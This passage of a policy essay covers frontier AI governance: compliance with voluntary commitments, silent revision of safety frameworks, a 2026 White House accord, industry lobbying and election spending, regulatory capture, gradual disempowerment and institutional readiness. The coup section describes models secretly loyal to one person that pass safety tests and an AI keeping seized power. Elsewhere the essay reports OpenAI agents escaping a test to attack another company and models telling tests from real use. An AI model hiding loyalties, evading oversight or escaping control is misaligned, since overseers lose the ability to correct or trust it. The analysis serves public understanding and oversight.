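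In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used the wording of the eight promises to split them into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the company has a program to detect insider threats. They searched what each of 16 companies had itself published by the end of 2024, ignoring leaks and press reports. A company scored on a question only if its own documents showed that it had done what it promised.

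OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The average was 53%. The six highest scores, all at least 60%, went to the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven of the 16, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero on it.

These scores measure documented compliance, and real compliance may be higher. Only one of the eight promises was about public reporting, so a company could keep the other seven without telling anyone. Companies also have good reason not to describe their defenses against theft in detail. Apple signed only in July 2024, five months before the cut-off. Some promises were also a poor fit for some companies, since several signatories mostly did not develop models and had few model weights to protect.

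The scores could also overrate companies. A company gets credit for a bug bounty program even if it would have had one without making a promise, and Wang and colleagues do not claim to know whether the promises led to the programs. They suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a promise, saying what they changed. Without something like that, a government has little idea what effect the promises had.

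### How much the frameworks commit companies to

Safety frameworks should be easier to check, because they are longer and written by the companies themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. The criteria came from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and covered how a company finds, measures and reduces risks and decides who is responsible.

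Anthropic scored highest with 34%. Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that it may be unfair to hold a field a few years old to the standards of aviation, so they also scored an imaginary company that matched the best of the twelve companies on every criterion. It would get 54%, three times the median. A typical developer could therefore improve a great deal by copying commitments its competitors had already made.

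The scores on individual criteria are more worrying than the totals. No company scored as high as 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many relied on words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. Most scored close to zero on looking for unknown dangers, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. For expensive decisions such as pausing development, the frameworks tended to use phrases like "may consider," which a company can honor without pausing.

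The grades cover only what companies wrote, and a company may behave better or worse than its documents suggest. Graders mostly checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and other graders would have given somewhat different scores. One of the graders, Siméon Campos, also helped develop the ideal they graded against, so companies with a different view of good risk management could fairly dispute the totals. The vague wording is harder to dispute because it appears in the documents themselves.

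### How the frameworks change

A company can also avoid breaking a commitment by changing it. Developers have good reasons to revise a framework, since tests go out of date and some safeguards turn out not to work. But if they don't say clearly what they changed, outsiders cannot tell whether they improved the framework or weakened it.

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026), a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, measured how often this happens. He collected every public version he could find of the frameworks of twelve developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. He then compared twelve pairs of successive versions and traced 710 commitments across them, classifying each as unchanged, strengthened, weakened, removed, moved to another document or new. He counted a change as material if it altered what the commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act,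 how firmly it bound them, what the company would disclose or what consequences would follow.

The study classifies each material change by how clearly the developer's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or a blog post, discloses it. Suppose a company used to promise outside testing before every release and now promises it once a year. If the changelog says so, the change is announced. If it mentions only "updates to our approach to outside testing," the announcement is partial, because readers learn where to look but not that the promise got weaker. If it doesn't mention outside testing at all, the change is silent.

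The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the account fails to identify. The strict version counts partially announced changes as failures, while the lenient version counts only those left out entirely. If a company makes ten changes, announces five fully and three partially, and leaves out two, its strict rate is 50% and its lenient rate is 20%.

Eight of the twelve revisions came with some account of what had changed. Together they contained 392 material changes. The strict rate was 64% and the lenient rate was 30%:

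| Revision | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| OpenAI, beta to version 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Microsoft, version 1 to 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% |

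The other four revisions were all xAI's, and it published no account of any of them.

Across all twelve revisions, companies materially changed 306 existing commitments in their frameworks. They weakened, removed or moved elsewhere 230 of them, or 75%. DeepMind's danger threshold for AI that speeds up research, for instance, had given doubling the pace as an example. DeepMind removed that number in the new version, while its announcement described its thresholds as "sharpened."

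On the strict measure, companies also failed to announce 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Zhu does not accuse anyone of hiding things, and the people who write changelogs may just be prouder of what they added. Either way, a reader who trusts the changelog is more likely to miss a weakening than a strengthening.

The 75% figure describes what happens to old promises and doesn't measure how safe the companies are. It leaves out the 173 new commitments that companies added in the same revisions. If every addition counted as a strengthening, weakenings would make up 48% of the total, which would suggest that the frameworks are changing more than shrinking. That count is too generous to the companies, because a new promise to publish a report doesn't make up for a lost promise to pause.

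The study's main weakness is that language models did much of the coding. A Claude model first coded all 710 commitments under written rules, and Zhu then reviewed the doubtful and disputed cases. More Claude models repeated the work as a check. No other person coded the documents independently, and Claude is made by Anthropic, whose framework is in the sample. Two of the checking models agreed with the final codes in only 76% of cases when choosing between announced, partially announced and silent, but in 94% when deciding only whether the company had mentioned the change at all. The lenient rate is therefore more trustworthy than the strict one. The strict rate also depends on how finely one divides a document, and it falls to 49% when counted by section instead of by commitment.

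Together, the three studies make it harder to say that companies break their promises. In a way, this difficulty is itself a weakness of voluntary promises, because companies rarely violate them openly when the wording is vague and they can rewrite it.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, a short document that Trump called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. He had ordered the government that same day to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence." Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which had both made the 2023 promises, did not sign, and neither did any Chinese developer.

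Each company agreed to set up four layers of control, as described by Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave in training and in use, and keep them from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any faults.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls too.
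4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that problems get fixed.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, and accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding," a phrase with no legal meaning, and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories made their promises publicly, so they can expect embarrassment if they break them.

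The companies appear free to choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private, and the accord includes no consequences for a breach, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*. A company that broke its word could still face action from the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, if its claims were deceptive. The commission has signaled that it can act against deceptive claims about AI without an AI-specific law, as BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* points out. It might bring a case against a company that told customers an outside auditor had approved its controls when no auditor had seen them, but probably not against one that hired a lenient auditor and said so.

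The president himself could also retaliate, as he did when Anthropic refused to lift its limits on government use. But fear of retaliation gives companies a reason to please the president rather than to be careful.

Measured against the nuclear and chemical cases, the accord looks like this:

| | Nuclear institute | Responsible Care, to 1996 | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Would one company's disaster hurt the others?** | Yes | Yes | Yes, though rivals could also win its customers |
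| **Is there a specific common standard?** | Yes | Only general codes | Not yet |
| **Do outsiders inspect?** | Yes, from the institute | No | Yes, but the company appears to choose them |
| **Does failure cost anything?** | Yes | Very little | The accord sets no penalty |
| **Can a regulator enforce the standard?** | It can close a plant | No | No |

The accord is closer to Responsible Care than to the nuclear institute. Its main improvement is the outside auditor, which Responsible Care lacked during the years that King and Lenox studied. But the text quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* has the auditor assess only whether controls are "operating as intended," and the company decides what is intended. A company could design an alarm that sounds when a model under test contacts more than 100 outside computers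 in an hour. The company would pass its audit if the alarm sounded at 101, even though a model could break into a single hospital without setting it off. Silent revision makes this worse, because an auditor who works from the current version of a company's standard will not notice that last year's was stricter.

The board committees will also differ a lot between companies. Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so the committee members who may have to overrule him will owe him their seats. OpenAI has had a safety committee with real powers since before the accord, but its models still broke out of a test in July.

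The accord is two months old, and some signatories do not think it is finished. Basu reports that Amodei called it "a start," and Prokerala's *Tech giants unite on safeguards for super intelligence* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg said much the same. Basu also reports that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, spoke as though the companies had now accepted responsibility and the work was done. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), Londono of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank usually wary of regulation, calls the accord a positive step in many ways but thinks it leaves questions open.

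The companies may yet build something stronger. Two weeks before the signing, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that they were looking at the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. FINRA is private, but brokers who deal with the public generally have to join, it can fine them or expel them from the business, and a federal agency supervises it. An AI body with all of those features would satisfy most of the conditions that the nuclear institute met, but one that copied only FINRA's private ownership would be another trade association.

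Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, also draws a warning from finance, accepting a narrow role for self-regulatory bodies but arguing that they cannot replace public oversight. Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, proposes an insurer owned jointly by the developers, which is closer to the nuclear model. Since each company would help pay for the others' accidents, each would have a reason to insist on common standards and investigate failures. That would give the companies the stake in one another's conduct that the accord assumes they already have. They would still compete, however, and a large enough disaster could bankrupt the insurer.

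The administration has since shown that not everything is voluntary. In October, its Super Intelligence Force told companies that reporting security incidents was "not optional," according to *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026).

### What the promises achieved

Voluntary commitments have achieved more than critics who dismiss them as public relations acknowledge. Safety frameworks began as one company's voluntary policy in September 2023. At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, sixteen companies promised to set risk thresholds in advance and to be accountable for staying within them, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies that have published a policy. That is a poor record of compliance for twenty signatories, but the idea has spread quickly given that it hardly existed a year earlier.

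Voluntary measures also let companies try different approaches before legislatures wrote one into law. A legislature that had tried to write detailed testing rules in early 2023 would have had little to copy and would probably have got much wrong. By 2025 it could require safety frameworks, which companies were already producing. California now requires large developers to publish one and can fine them up to $1 million per violation. New York has passed a similar law. These laws cover even companies that would not have made such a promise voluntarily. In the European Union, companies can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, which obliges them to keep a framework and send it to regulators.

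This argument defends the early promises well, but it is a weaker case for relying on promises in 2026, when lawmakers have something to copy. It also has a flaw, because the laws kept the companies' practice of writing their own standards, which leaves a company with a vague framework less to violate. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what would count as a violation in California. Even a clear violation would cost little, since a $1 million fine is 0.005% of the revenue from a release that earned $20 billion.

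Revisions have the same problem, because neither California's law nor the European code requires a company to list every commitment it altered. California requires a company that materially changes its framework to publish a justification within 30 days, and the European code requires a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed. In Zhu's sample, the strict silent revision rate was 60% for revisions before California's law took effect in January 2026 and 67% for those after. There is no sign yet that the law has helped, but eight revisions are too few to rule out an effect.

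Companies could easily fix this part by publishing a redline, a copy of the new version with every change marked. Anthropic has done so for five of its seven revisions, but not for version 3.0, the largest, in which it gave up its promise to pause.

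## Turning commercial strength into political power

A company that finds a law inconvenient can pay lobbyists to get it changed and help elect legislators who agree with the company. If officials need its expertise or products, it may get its way without spending much on lobbying or elections. In the worst case, people in control of very capable AI could ignore the law because nobody would be able to enforce it against them.

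### Capture and advice

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. In the classic account, *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries often want regulation and give politicians votes and money in return. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let any new airline onto America's main routes since its creation in 1938.

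Suppose a rule costs each of 100 million passengers $3 a year and brings ten airlines $30 million each. Each airline has good reason to spend $1 million to keep the rule, but a passenger has little reason to give up an evening fighting it to save $3.

But regulators also need advice from companies. Suppose a draft rule gives developers a week to test whether a model could help someone make a nerve agent, and one developer's laboratory records show that a proper test takes a month. If the regulator checks the records and extends the deadline, the public gets a better test. The same extension would be capture if the regulator's director granted it because she hoped to work for the developer. Outsiders therefore cannot detect capture just by comparing a rule with what companies asked for.

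*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes a much broader definition from the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, which includes any way special interests affect what the state does. Under that definition, a cancer charity's successful campaign for a warning label on cigarettes counts as capture of the government.

In 2024, Kevin Wei and three colleagues interviewed 17 experts about how capture might happen in AI policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or steering which problems officials discuss. Thirteen mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, ten mentioned influence over academics and nine mentioned control of information. The experts mostly feared that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or regulation that favored some goals too heavily. The interviews recorded experts' concerns but could not show how often capture happened, and they took place before most of the industry's political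 spending.

### Lobbyists

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying the federal government in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. Meta alone spent $5.9 million, the most of any big technology company (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*).

The growth in lobbying spending comes mainly from newcomers. In the first half of the year, Anthropic nearly tripled its spending to $3.53 million and OpenAI nearly doubled its spending to $2.22 million, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times report. Google and Microsoft spent more, about $6.5 million and $5 million, but their spending was roughly the same as in previous years.

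These sums are small for the companies. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in about $7.7 million an hour, which is more than all three companies in POGO's count spent on federal lobbyists in three months. The developers could increase their lobbying spending tenfold with little effect on their finances.

Members of Congress have introduced at least 99 bills on AI in the current session, about half of them meant to reduce harms, so AI companies have plenty to lobby about. Some companies support more oversight, and one of them has paid for a campaign in favor of it. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a non-profit that campaigns for AI safeguards, therefore exaggerated when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation."

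### The 2026 midterms

Companies, executives and investors also tried to influence who would write the laws. They did so through super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. The money came from two rival networks, whose finances Sledge (2026) also examined in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*:

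| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| **What it wants** | Light regulation, and one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| **Prominent backers** | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each); OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna | Dario Amodei ($1 million); Anthropic, which gave millions to an associated non-profit on condition that it not spend them on elections |
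| **Spending on Alex Bores** | More than $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |

More than a quarter of the $79 million went to one Democratic primary in New York, where Bores, a state legislator who had co-written the state's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, was a candidate. He lost, although his supporters outspent Leading the Future by nearly two to one. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future's spending achieved little beyond warning other legislators.

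The general election in November went badly for the industry. Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina, more than it spent on any other competitive race. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline." On the same night, voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that anger over data centers also helped Democrats win control of Congress. Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

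Campaign ads funded by AI super PACs often had little to do with AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) analyzed more than 300 online video campaigns. One ad praised a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA," President Trump's political movement, while another recommended a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior."

The defeats are good evidence that AI companies cannot simply buy elections, but weaker evidence that their money achieved nothing. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, most of it on safe seats. Spending on a candidate who is certain to win doesn't change the result, but it may make her more willing to listen to the companies later. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes the cryptocurrency industry using the same method. The industry's main super PAC backed the winner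 in all 74 races with a clear or likely favorite, but in only 10 of 18 competitive ones. White thinks these groups get much of their influence from lawmakers' fear of them, and that this year's losses have greatly reduced it.

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) puts the industry's donations ahead of the midterms at more than $180 million. This is higher than the $79 million that super PACs spent on particular seats because it counts what donors gave, including gifts to groups that don't reveal their donors. The center, which campaigns for limits on political money, argues that such sums drown out ordinary voters. That is hard to reconcile with the ballot measures, but voters are more likely to prevail on data centers because they can see them and pay the electricity bills. Few people follow debates about how a developer should test a model for dangerous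 abilities, so if Stigler was right, money will have more influence there.

### Who knows enough to write the rules

Developers know more than anyone else about their own models. *Law Proofing the Future* lists rapid innovation, the industry's superior knowledge and the concentration of resources in a few companies as reasons to expect regulatory capture in AI. Officials who realize how little they know ask experts for help, and many of those experts work for companies with a stake in the advice.

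Public comments are one place to look for this kind of influence. U.S. federal agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule and consider the public's comments before issuing it. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 proposals and requests for information about AI, and used language models to extract and help classify the evidence each comment cited.

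Businesses' comments cited less evidence than other commenters' did, which suggests that companies were not overwhelming regulators with technical material. At equal length, comments from universities had 2.4 times as many citations as those from businesses, and comments from civil society groups had 2.3 times as many. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Trade associations, which represent businesses, cited legal sources more than three times as often as the businesses themselves, so companies may leave the formal arguments to them.

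Developers get most of their advantage from information that a count of citations doesn't capture. If a company has found in private tests that a cheap safeguard works, it can leave the result out of its comment and call the safeguard impractical. The study also doesn't cover private meetings. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that the industry has an enormous advantage in lobbying, the media and testimony to Congress. Even public comments may affect rules less than agencies' attention to them suggests. The study cites an analysis of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

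The best protection is a regulator that can run the test itself, because it can then consider a company's advice without having to take it on trust.

### When strict rules help the strong

Opponents of regulation also allege capture, because a company can profit from a strict rule that hurts its rivals more. If every developer had to pay $20 million a year for an audit, Anthropic would pay about 0.03% of its current annualized revenue, while a start-up with annual revenue of $50 million would pay 40%. *Law Proofing the Future* warns that lawmakers who rush to protect the public may expose it to the subtler and longer-lasting danger of capture.

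Anthropic is an obvious company to suspect of using regulation to hold back smaller competitors, since it presents itself as the careful developer and supports a campaign for stronger rules. Its motives are hard to establish from outside, but the laws are public. California requires only frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework. This imposes compliance costs on Anthropic and OpenAI but not on start-ups below the threshold, so the requirement is a poor way to protect large companies from small ones.

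*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a central government regulator but grants that technology companies have rarely lobbied in recent decades for rules that keep competitors out. It also warns of pressure from other established groups whose work AI threatens, including lawyers, teachers, health care providers and media companies. For example, a rule that only licensed lawyers may answer questions about eviction would protect tenants from bad advice, but it would also protect lawyers from cheap competition. A regulator that adopted the rule at the request of a lawyers' association could easily persuade itself that it was acting for the tenants.

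Amodei favors some regulation but writes that rules often backfire, especially in a fast-changing field. He wants them to be simple and no more burdensome than necessary. This is sensible advice, although it also suits a company that would have to obey the rules.

### Depending on a few suppliers

A government that depends on a company may want to act against it but be unable to bear the consequences. This differs from regulatory capture, in which the regulator could act but doesn't want to.

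Suppose a welfare agency uses one developer's AI agents to pay benefits to eight million people. The agency has let go most of the staff who used to do this work, and switching suppliers would take 18 months. A regulator then discovers that the agents are leaking claimants' medical records. It has the legal power to order the system offline, but millions of people would then miss their rent. Everyone involved can see that the regulator will not give the order, so the developer does not need to lobby against it.

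In June 2025, for example, Trump threatened to end Elon Musk's government contracts during a public quarrel. Musk replied that SpaceX would begin decommissioning Dragon, the only American spacecraft then regularly taking crews to the International Space Station. He withdrew the threat within hours. SpaceX needed the government's money as much as the government needed the spacecraft, so neither could easily carry out its threat. SpaceX now also owns xAI, Musk's AI company.

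The government is not yet in this position with AI. When Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology in February 2026, he evidently thought they could manage without it. Having several developers helps, even though competition also makes them less cautious. The welfare agency would also be much safer if it had kept a second supplier and enough people who still knew how to pay benefits.

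### Governments with aims of their own

Trump's order punished Anthropic for refusing to allow mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, which shows that governments have interests of their own.

The government has a serious argument that elected officials, not a supplier, should decide among the lawful uses of a military tool. Nobody elected Amodei, and a company that could veto public policy would have the kind of power its critics fear. But a use can be lawful only because lawmakers never imagined it, as with recording and analyzing every public conversation. In such cases, a supplier's refusal may be the only thing preventing that use until legislators or judges address it. This protection is weak because the government can look for a more willing supplier.

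Officials may also want AI to favor their side. In July 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met standards of truth-seeking and "ideological neutrality." The order described diversity, equity and inclusion as a destructive ideology. The administration that wrote the standard also has a large say in whether a model meets it, though supporters could fairly say that taxpayers should not fund a biased chatbot. The same month, Missouri's attorney general demanded documents from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta after a report that chatbots had ranked Trump last among five recent presidents on antisemitism. Whether or not the ranking was fair, a company facing such a demand has a reason to make its model's answers more favorable to the president.

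The AI industry joined other businesses in giving millions to Trump's second inauguration, which Campaign Legal Center calls an open invitation to bribery. A donor may be trying to buy a favor or avoid punishment, and the payment looks the same either way.

A regulator with the power to block dangerous models could also block models that produce criticism of the government, which complicates the case for stronger public institutions. The regulator would need independence from politicians as well as from companies.

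### A state that no longer needs its people

Even a selfish government has reasons to treat people tolerably, because it needs their taxes, their work and their cooperation. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that AI could remove those reasons without anyone planning it. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures currently serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
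2. People influence these systems deliberately, for instance by voting or choosing what to buy. They also influence them without trying, because the systems cannot run without human work and thought.
3. If AI takes over the work and the thinking, people lose some of both kinds of influence.
4. Some of these systems already reward behavior that harms people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
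5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others. Companies that grow rich by replacing workers can spend the money on politics, and friendlier laws then make them richer.
6. If all the systems drift away from people's interests together, humanity could permanently lose control of its future, and perhaps the means to survive.

Taxes show how the second and third steps work. Suppose a government collects $100 billion a year, $80 billion of it from people's wages and spending. A crackdown that drives a tenth of its workers abroad would cost it about $8 billion a year. Now suppose AI companies pay $90 billion and the population pays $10 billion. The same crackdown would cost only $1 billion, while losing one large AI company might cost $30 billion. The government would then have much less reason to listen to its citizens and much more reason to listen to the company.

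Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue and so tend to depend less on their citizens. They think AI could reduce that dependence further. An oil state still needs human soldiers and police officers, who can refuse orders, but AI could do much of that work too.

The paper argues that even if people noticed what was happening, they would need working institutions to stop it, and the same pressures would be weakening those institutions. Rapid economic growth might also hide the problem. The paper concedes that nobody has a "concrete plausible plan" for preventing this.

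A harder objection is that people can keep political power without being economically useful. Retired people do little paid work and would be little use in a war, yet few elected politicians dare to cut their pensions. Norway has earned a lot of money from oil and is still one of the world's most democratic countries. Research on other oil states is divided. The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found in 2011 that oil wealth did not push countries toward dictatorship over the long run, while Michael Ross found that it has hindered democracy since the 1970s.

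Neither example fully answers the argument. Pensioners have the support of workers who expect to retire one day, and Norway still needed Norwegians to staff its courts, police and army. No country has ever been able to do without most of its people, so no historical example can settle the question. But the examples show that the third step is too pessimistic if it means that voting has no power once people stop being needed. Norway was a well-established democracy before it found oil, which suggests that a country's chances depend on the institutions it has when the money arrives.

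The change should also be visible in advance. American workers have received about 60% of national income for more than a century, according to figures in the paper, so a lasting fall well below that level would be a warning.

### Seizing power with few accomplices

Gradual disempowerment can happen without anyone wanting power, but Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar's 2025 report on AI-enabled coups considers what could happen if someone does want it.

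Their argument starts from the fact that nobody can seize a country alone. A coup needs soldiers, officials and engineers, and any of them can refuse. In August 1991, officers of the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. If AI systems could do the work of such people, a plotter would no longer have to persuade them. The report describes three ways in which AI could help:

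- **Open loyalty.** A head of state replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that follow his orders. He no longer has to worry that a general will refuse to fire on protesters.
- **Secret loyalty.** A developer's chief executive has a model trained to serve him while passing every safety test. If that model helps to build its successors, it could give them the same hidden loyalty, and the army might buy one of them.
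- **Exclusive access.** A few people at a company or in a government keep a much more capable model to themselves and use it for hacking, weapons design and strategy.

Amodei similarly fears what a dictator or a "rogue corporate actor" could do with a "country of geniuses in a datacenter," equivalent to 50 million people more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. He ranks AI companies last among the actors to watch, behind three kinds of government. Companies have the data centers, the best understanding of the models and, in some cases, daily contact with hundreds of millions of users. But they lack a state's legitimacy and physical means of control, and much of what they would have to do to take power is illegal.

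The best objection is that other people would have capable AI too. A developer that tried to take over the United States would face a government with an army, control over the company's electricity supply and access to rival models that might be only a few months behind. To succeed, the developer would need either a very large lead or AI systems already inside the armed forces that were secretly loyal to it.

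This objection is much less reassuring about a head of state, who already commands the army and could order developers to hand over their best models or to stop supplying his opponents. The report's argument is therefore stronger for governments than for companies, which matches Amodei's ranking.

Plotters would also have to trust their AI. A system able to seize a country for a plotter might be able to keep it for itself, and by then he would have few human allies left to help him take it back. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked another company although nobody at OpenAI wanted them to. That might deter a cautious plotter, but a reckless one might go ahead anyway, and if he wrongly trusted the system, everyone else would suffer along with him.

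No government or company is known to have attempted such a coup, and armies still consist mostly of people. But the two uses that Anthropic refused to allow would both make a coup easier. AI surveillance of the whole population would reduce a ruler's need for informers, and fully autonomous weapons would reduce the need for soldiers.

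## What institutional readiness means and how it is measured

The fourth premise of the critics' argument is that public institutions are not ready to correct the people who direct frontier AI. Institutional readiness is the ability of these institutions to notice a given level of AI capability, understand it, decide on limits to it and enforce them in time. It depends on the AI as well as the institution, so a regulator that has not changed can be ready for one year's models and unready for the next year's.

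Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has measured how fast this can happen. The AI minister, Narayan (2026), told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* that the length of the hacking tasks that models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that most of the newest models were well ahead of this trend. Suppose the best models can do hacking jobs that take a skilled person one hour, and a testing body's hardest exercise takes eight hours. If the length doubles every five months, models will catch up with the exercise in 15 months. After that, the exercise can't distinguish a strong model from a much stronger one, and the testers need harder exercises to stay as ready as they were.

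Whether a country is "ready for AI" depends on which AI is meant. An office with five staff and a complaints line might cope with a chatbot that flatters its users, but it would be useless against a model that could shut off a city's water.

### Seven parts of readiness

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that could help an amateur take over the controls of a water treatment plant. Public institutions would need seven things to deal with it:

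| Part | What it means in this case |
|---|---|
| **Detecting** | Officials find out what the model can do before criminals do. |
| **Understanding** | They can tell a real danger from an exaggerated one and judge whether a safeguard works. |
| **Authority** | They can lawfully demand the safeguard or stop the release. |
| **Speed** | They can act before the release date. |
| **Independence** | They would decide the same way whether the developer was the president's friend or enemy. |
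| **Legitimacy** | People accept their right to decide, and anyone who disagrees can challenge the decision. |
| **Recovery** | If an attack happens anyway, they can restore the water, find the cause and prevent a repeat. |

A high score on one part of readiness doesn't always make up for a low score on another. The power to stop a release doesn't help if nobody detects the danger. Recovery can make up for slow detection when the harm is small and reversible, as it was when OpenAI withdrew its flattering update within days, but not in an epidemic. Institutions therefore need to be much readier for harms they could not undo.

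Independence and legitimacy can also conflict. A regulator whom nobody can dismiss is safe from an angry president but also unaccountable to voters. Democracies usually handle this conflict in central banks and courts by giving officials long terms, requiring them to publish the reasons for their decisions and letting the legislature change their powers.

In many national indices, "readiness" means how prepared a country is to adopt AI. The International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index, for example, scores countries on digital infrastructure, workers' skills, innovation and regulation. A country with fast internet and plenty of engineers can score well on most of these measures and still have no way to stop a dangerous model. Adopting AI quickly can even make a country less ready to govern it, if its agencies depend on systems they cannot switch off without disrupting their own work.

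An institution may be ready to adopt one AI system but not another. In *Beyond Model Readiness*, Legara, Jose and Martinez (2026) describe a large public education system that wanted to screen young children's growth using photographs. The team collected data and began developing a model within two months. Extending data collection to other schools took more than six further months, because the team had to negotiate approval and access across many sites. The schools also needed qualified people to see the children the model flagged. Legara and colleagues point out that a ministry can be "AI ready" in general but lack the staff, data agreements or legal basis that a particular system requires. The same is true of governing AI, so the useful question is whether an institution can deal with a particular model.

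### A regulator that cannot test

Suppose a regulator can inspect any developer and ban any model, but has neither the engineers nor the computers to run one. The developer of the water model sends it a 200-page report concluding that the safeguards are adequate. The regulator's powers add little if it takes the report on trust, but if it bans the model as a precaution, the same reasoning will lead it to ban many harmless models.

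Chatham House, a London think tank, argues that most regulators have this weakness and also lack much of the authority. They rely on what developers report or agree to show them, because they don't have the computing power for independent tests and cannot hire enough technical staff. Britain committed £100 million over two years when it set up its institute in 2023. Anthropic's commitments for the next twelve months average about ten times that two-year total each week.

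More money would solve only part of the problem. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers also know which data they trained a model on, which safety problems came up and how the model did in internal tests. They have in-house systems that are more capable than the ones they sell. Some models can now tell a test from real use, so even a well-equipped regulator might see only good behavior.

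### Institutes that can test but not forbid

Britain's AI Security Institute has technical expertise but no legal power to make a company share a model, so it relies on developers' goodwill. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release, and with attracting top technical staff while paying less than companies do. Ten other countries have set up similar bodies.

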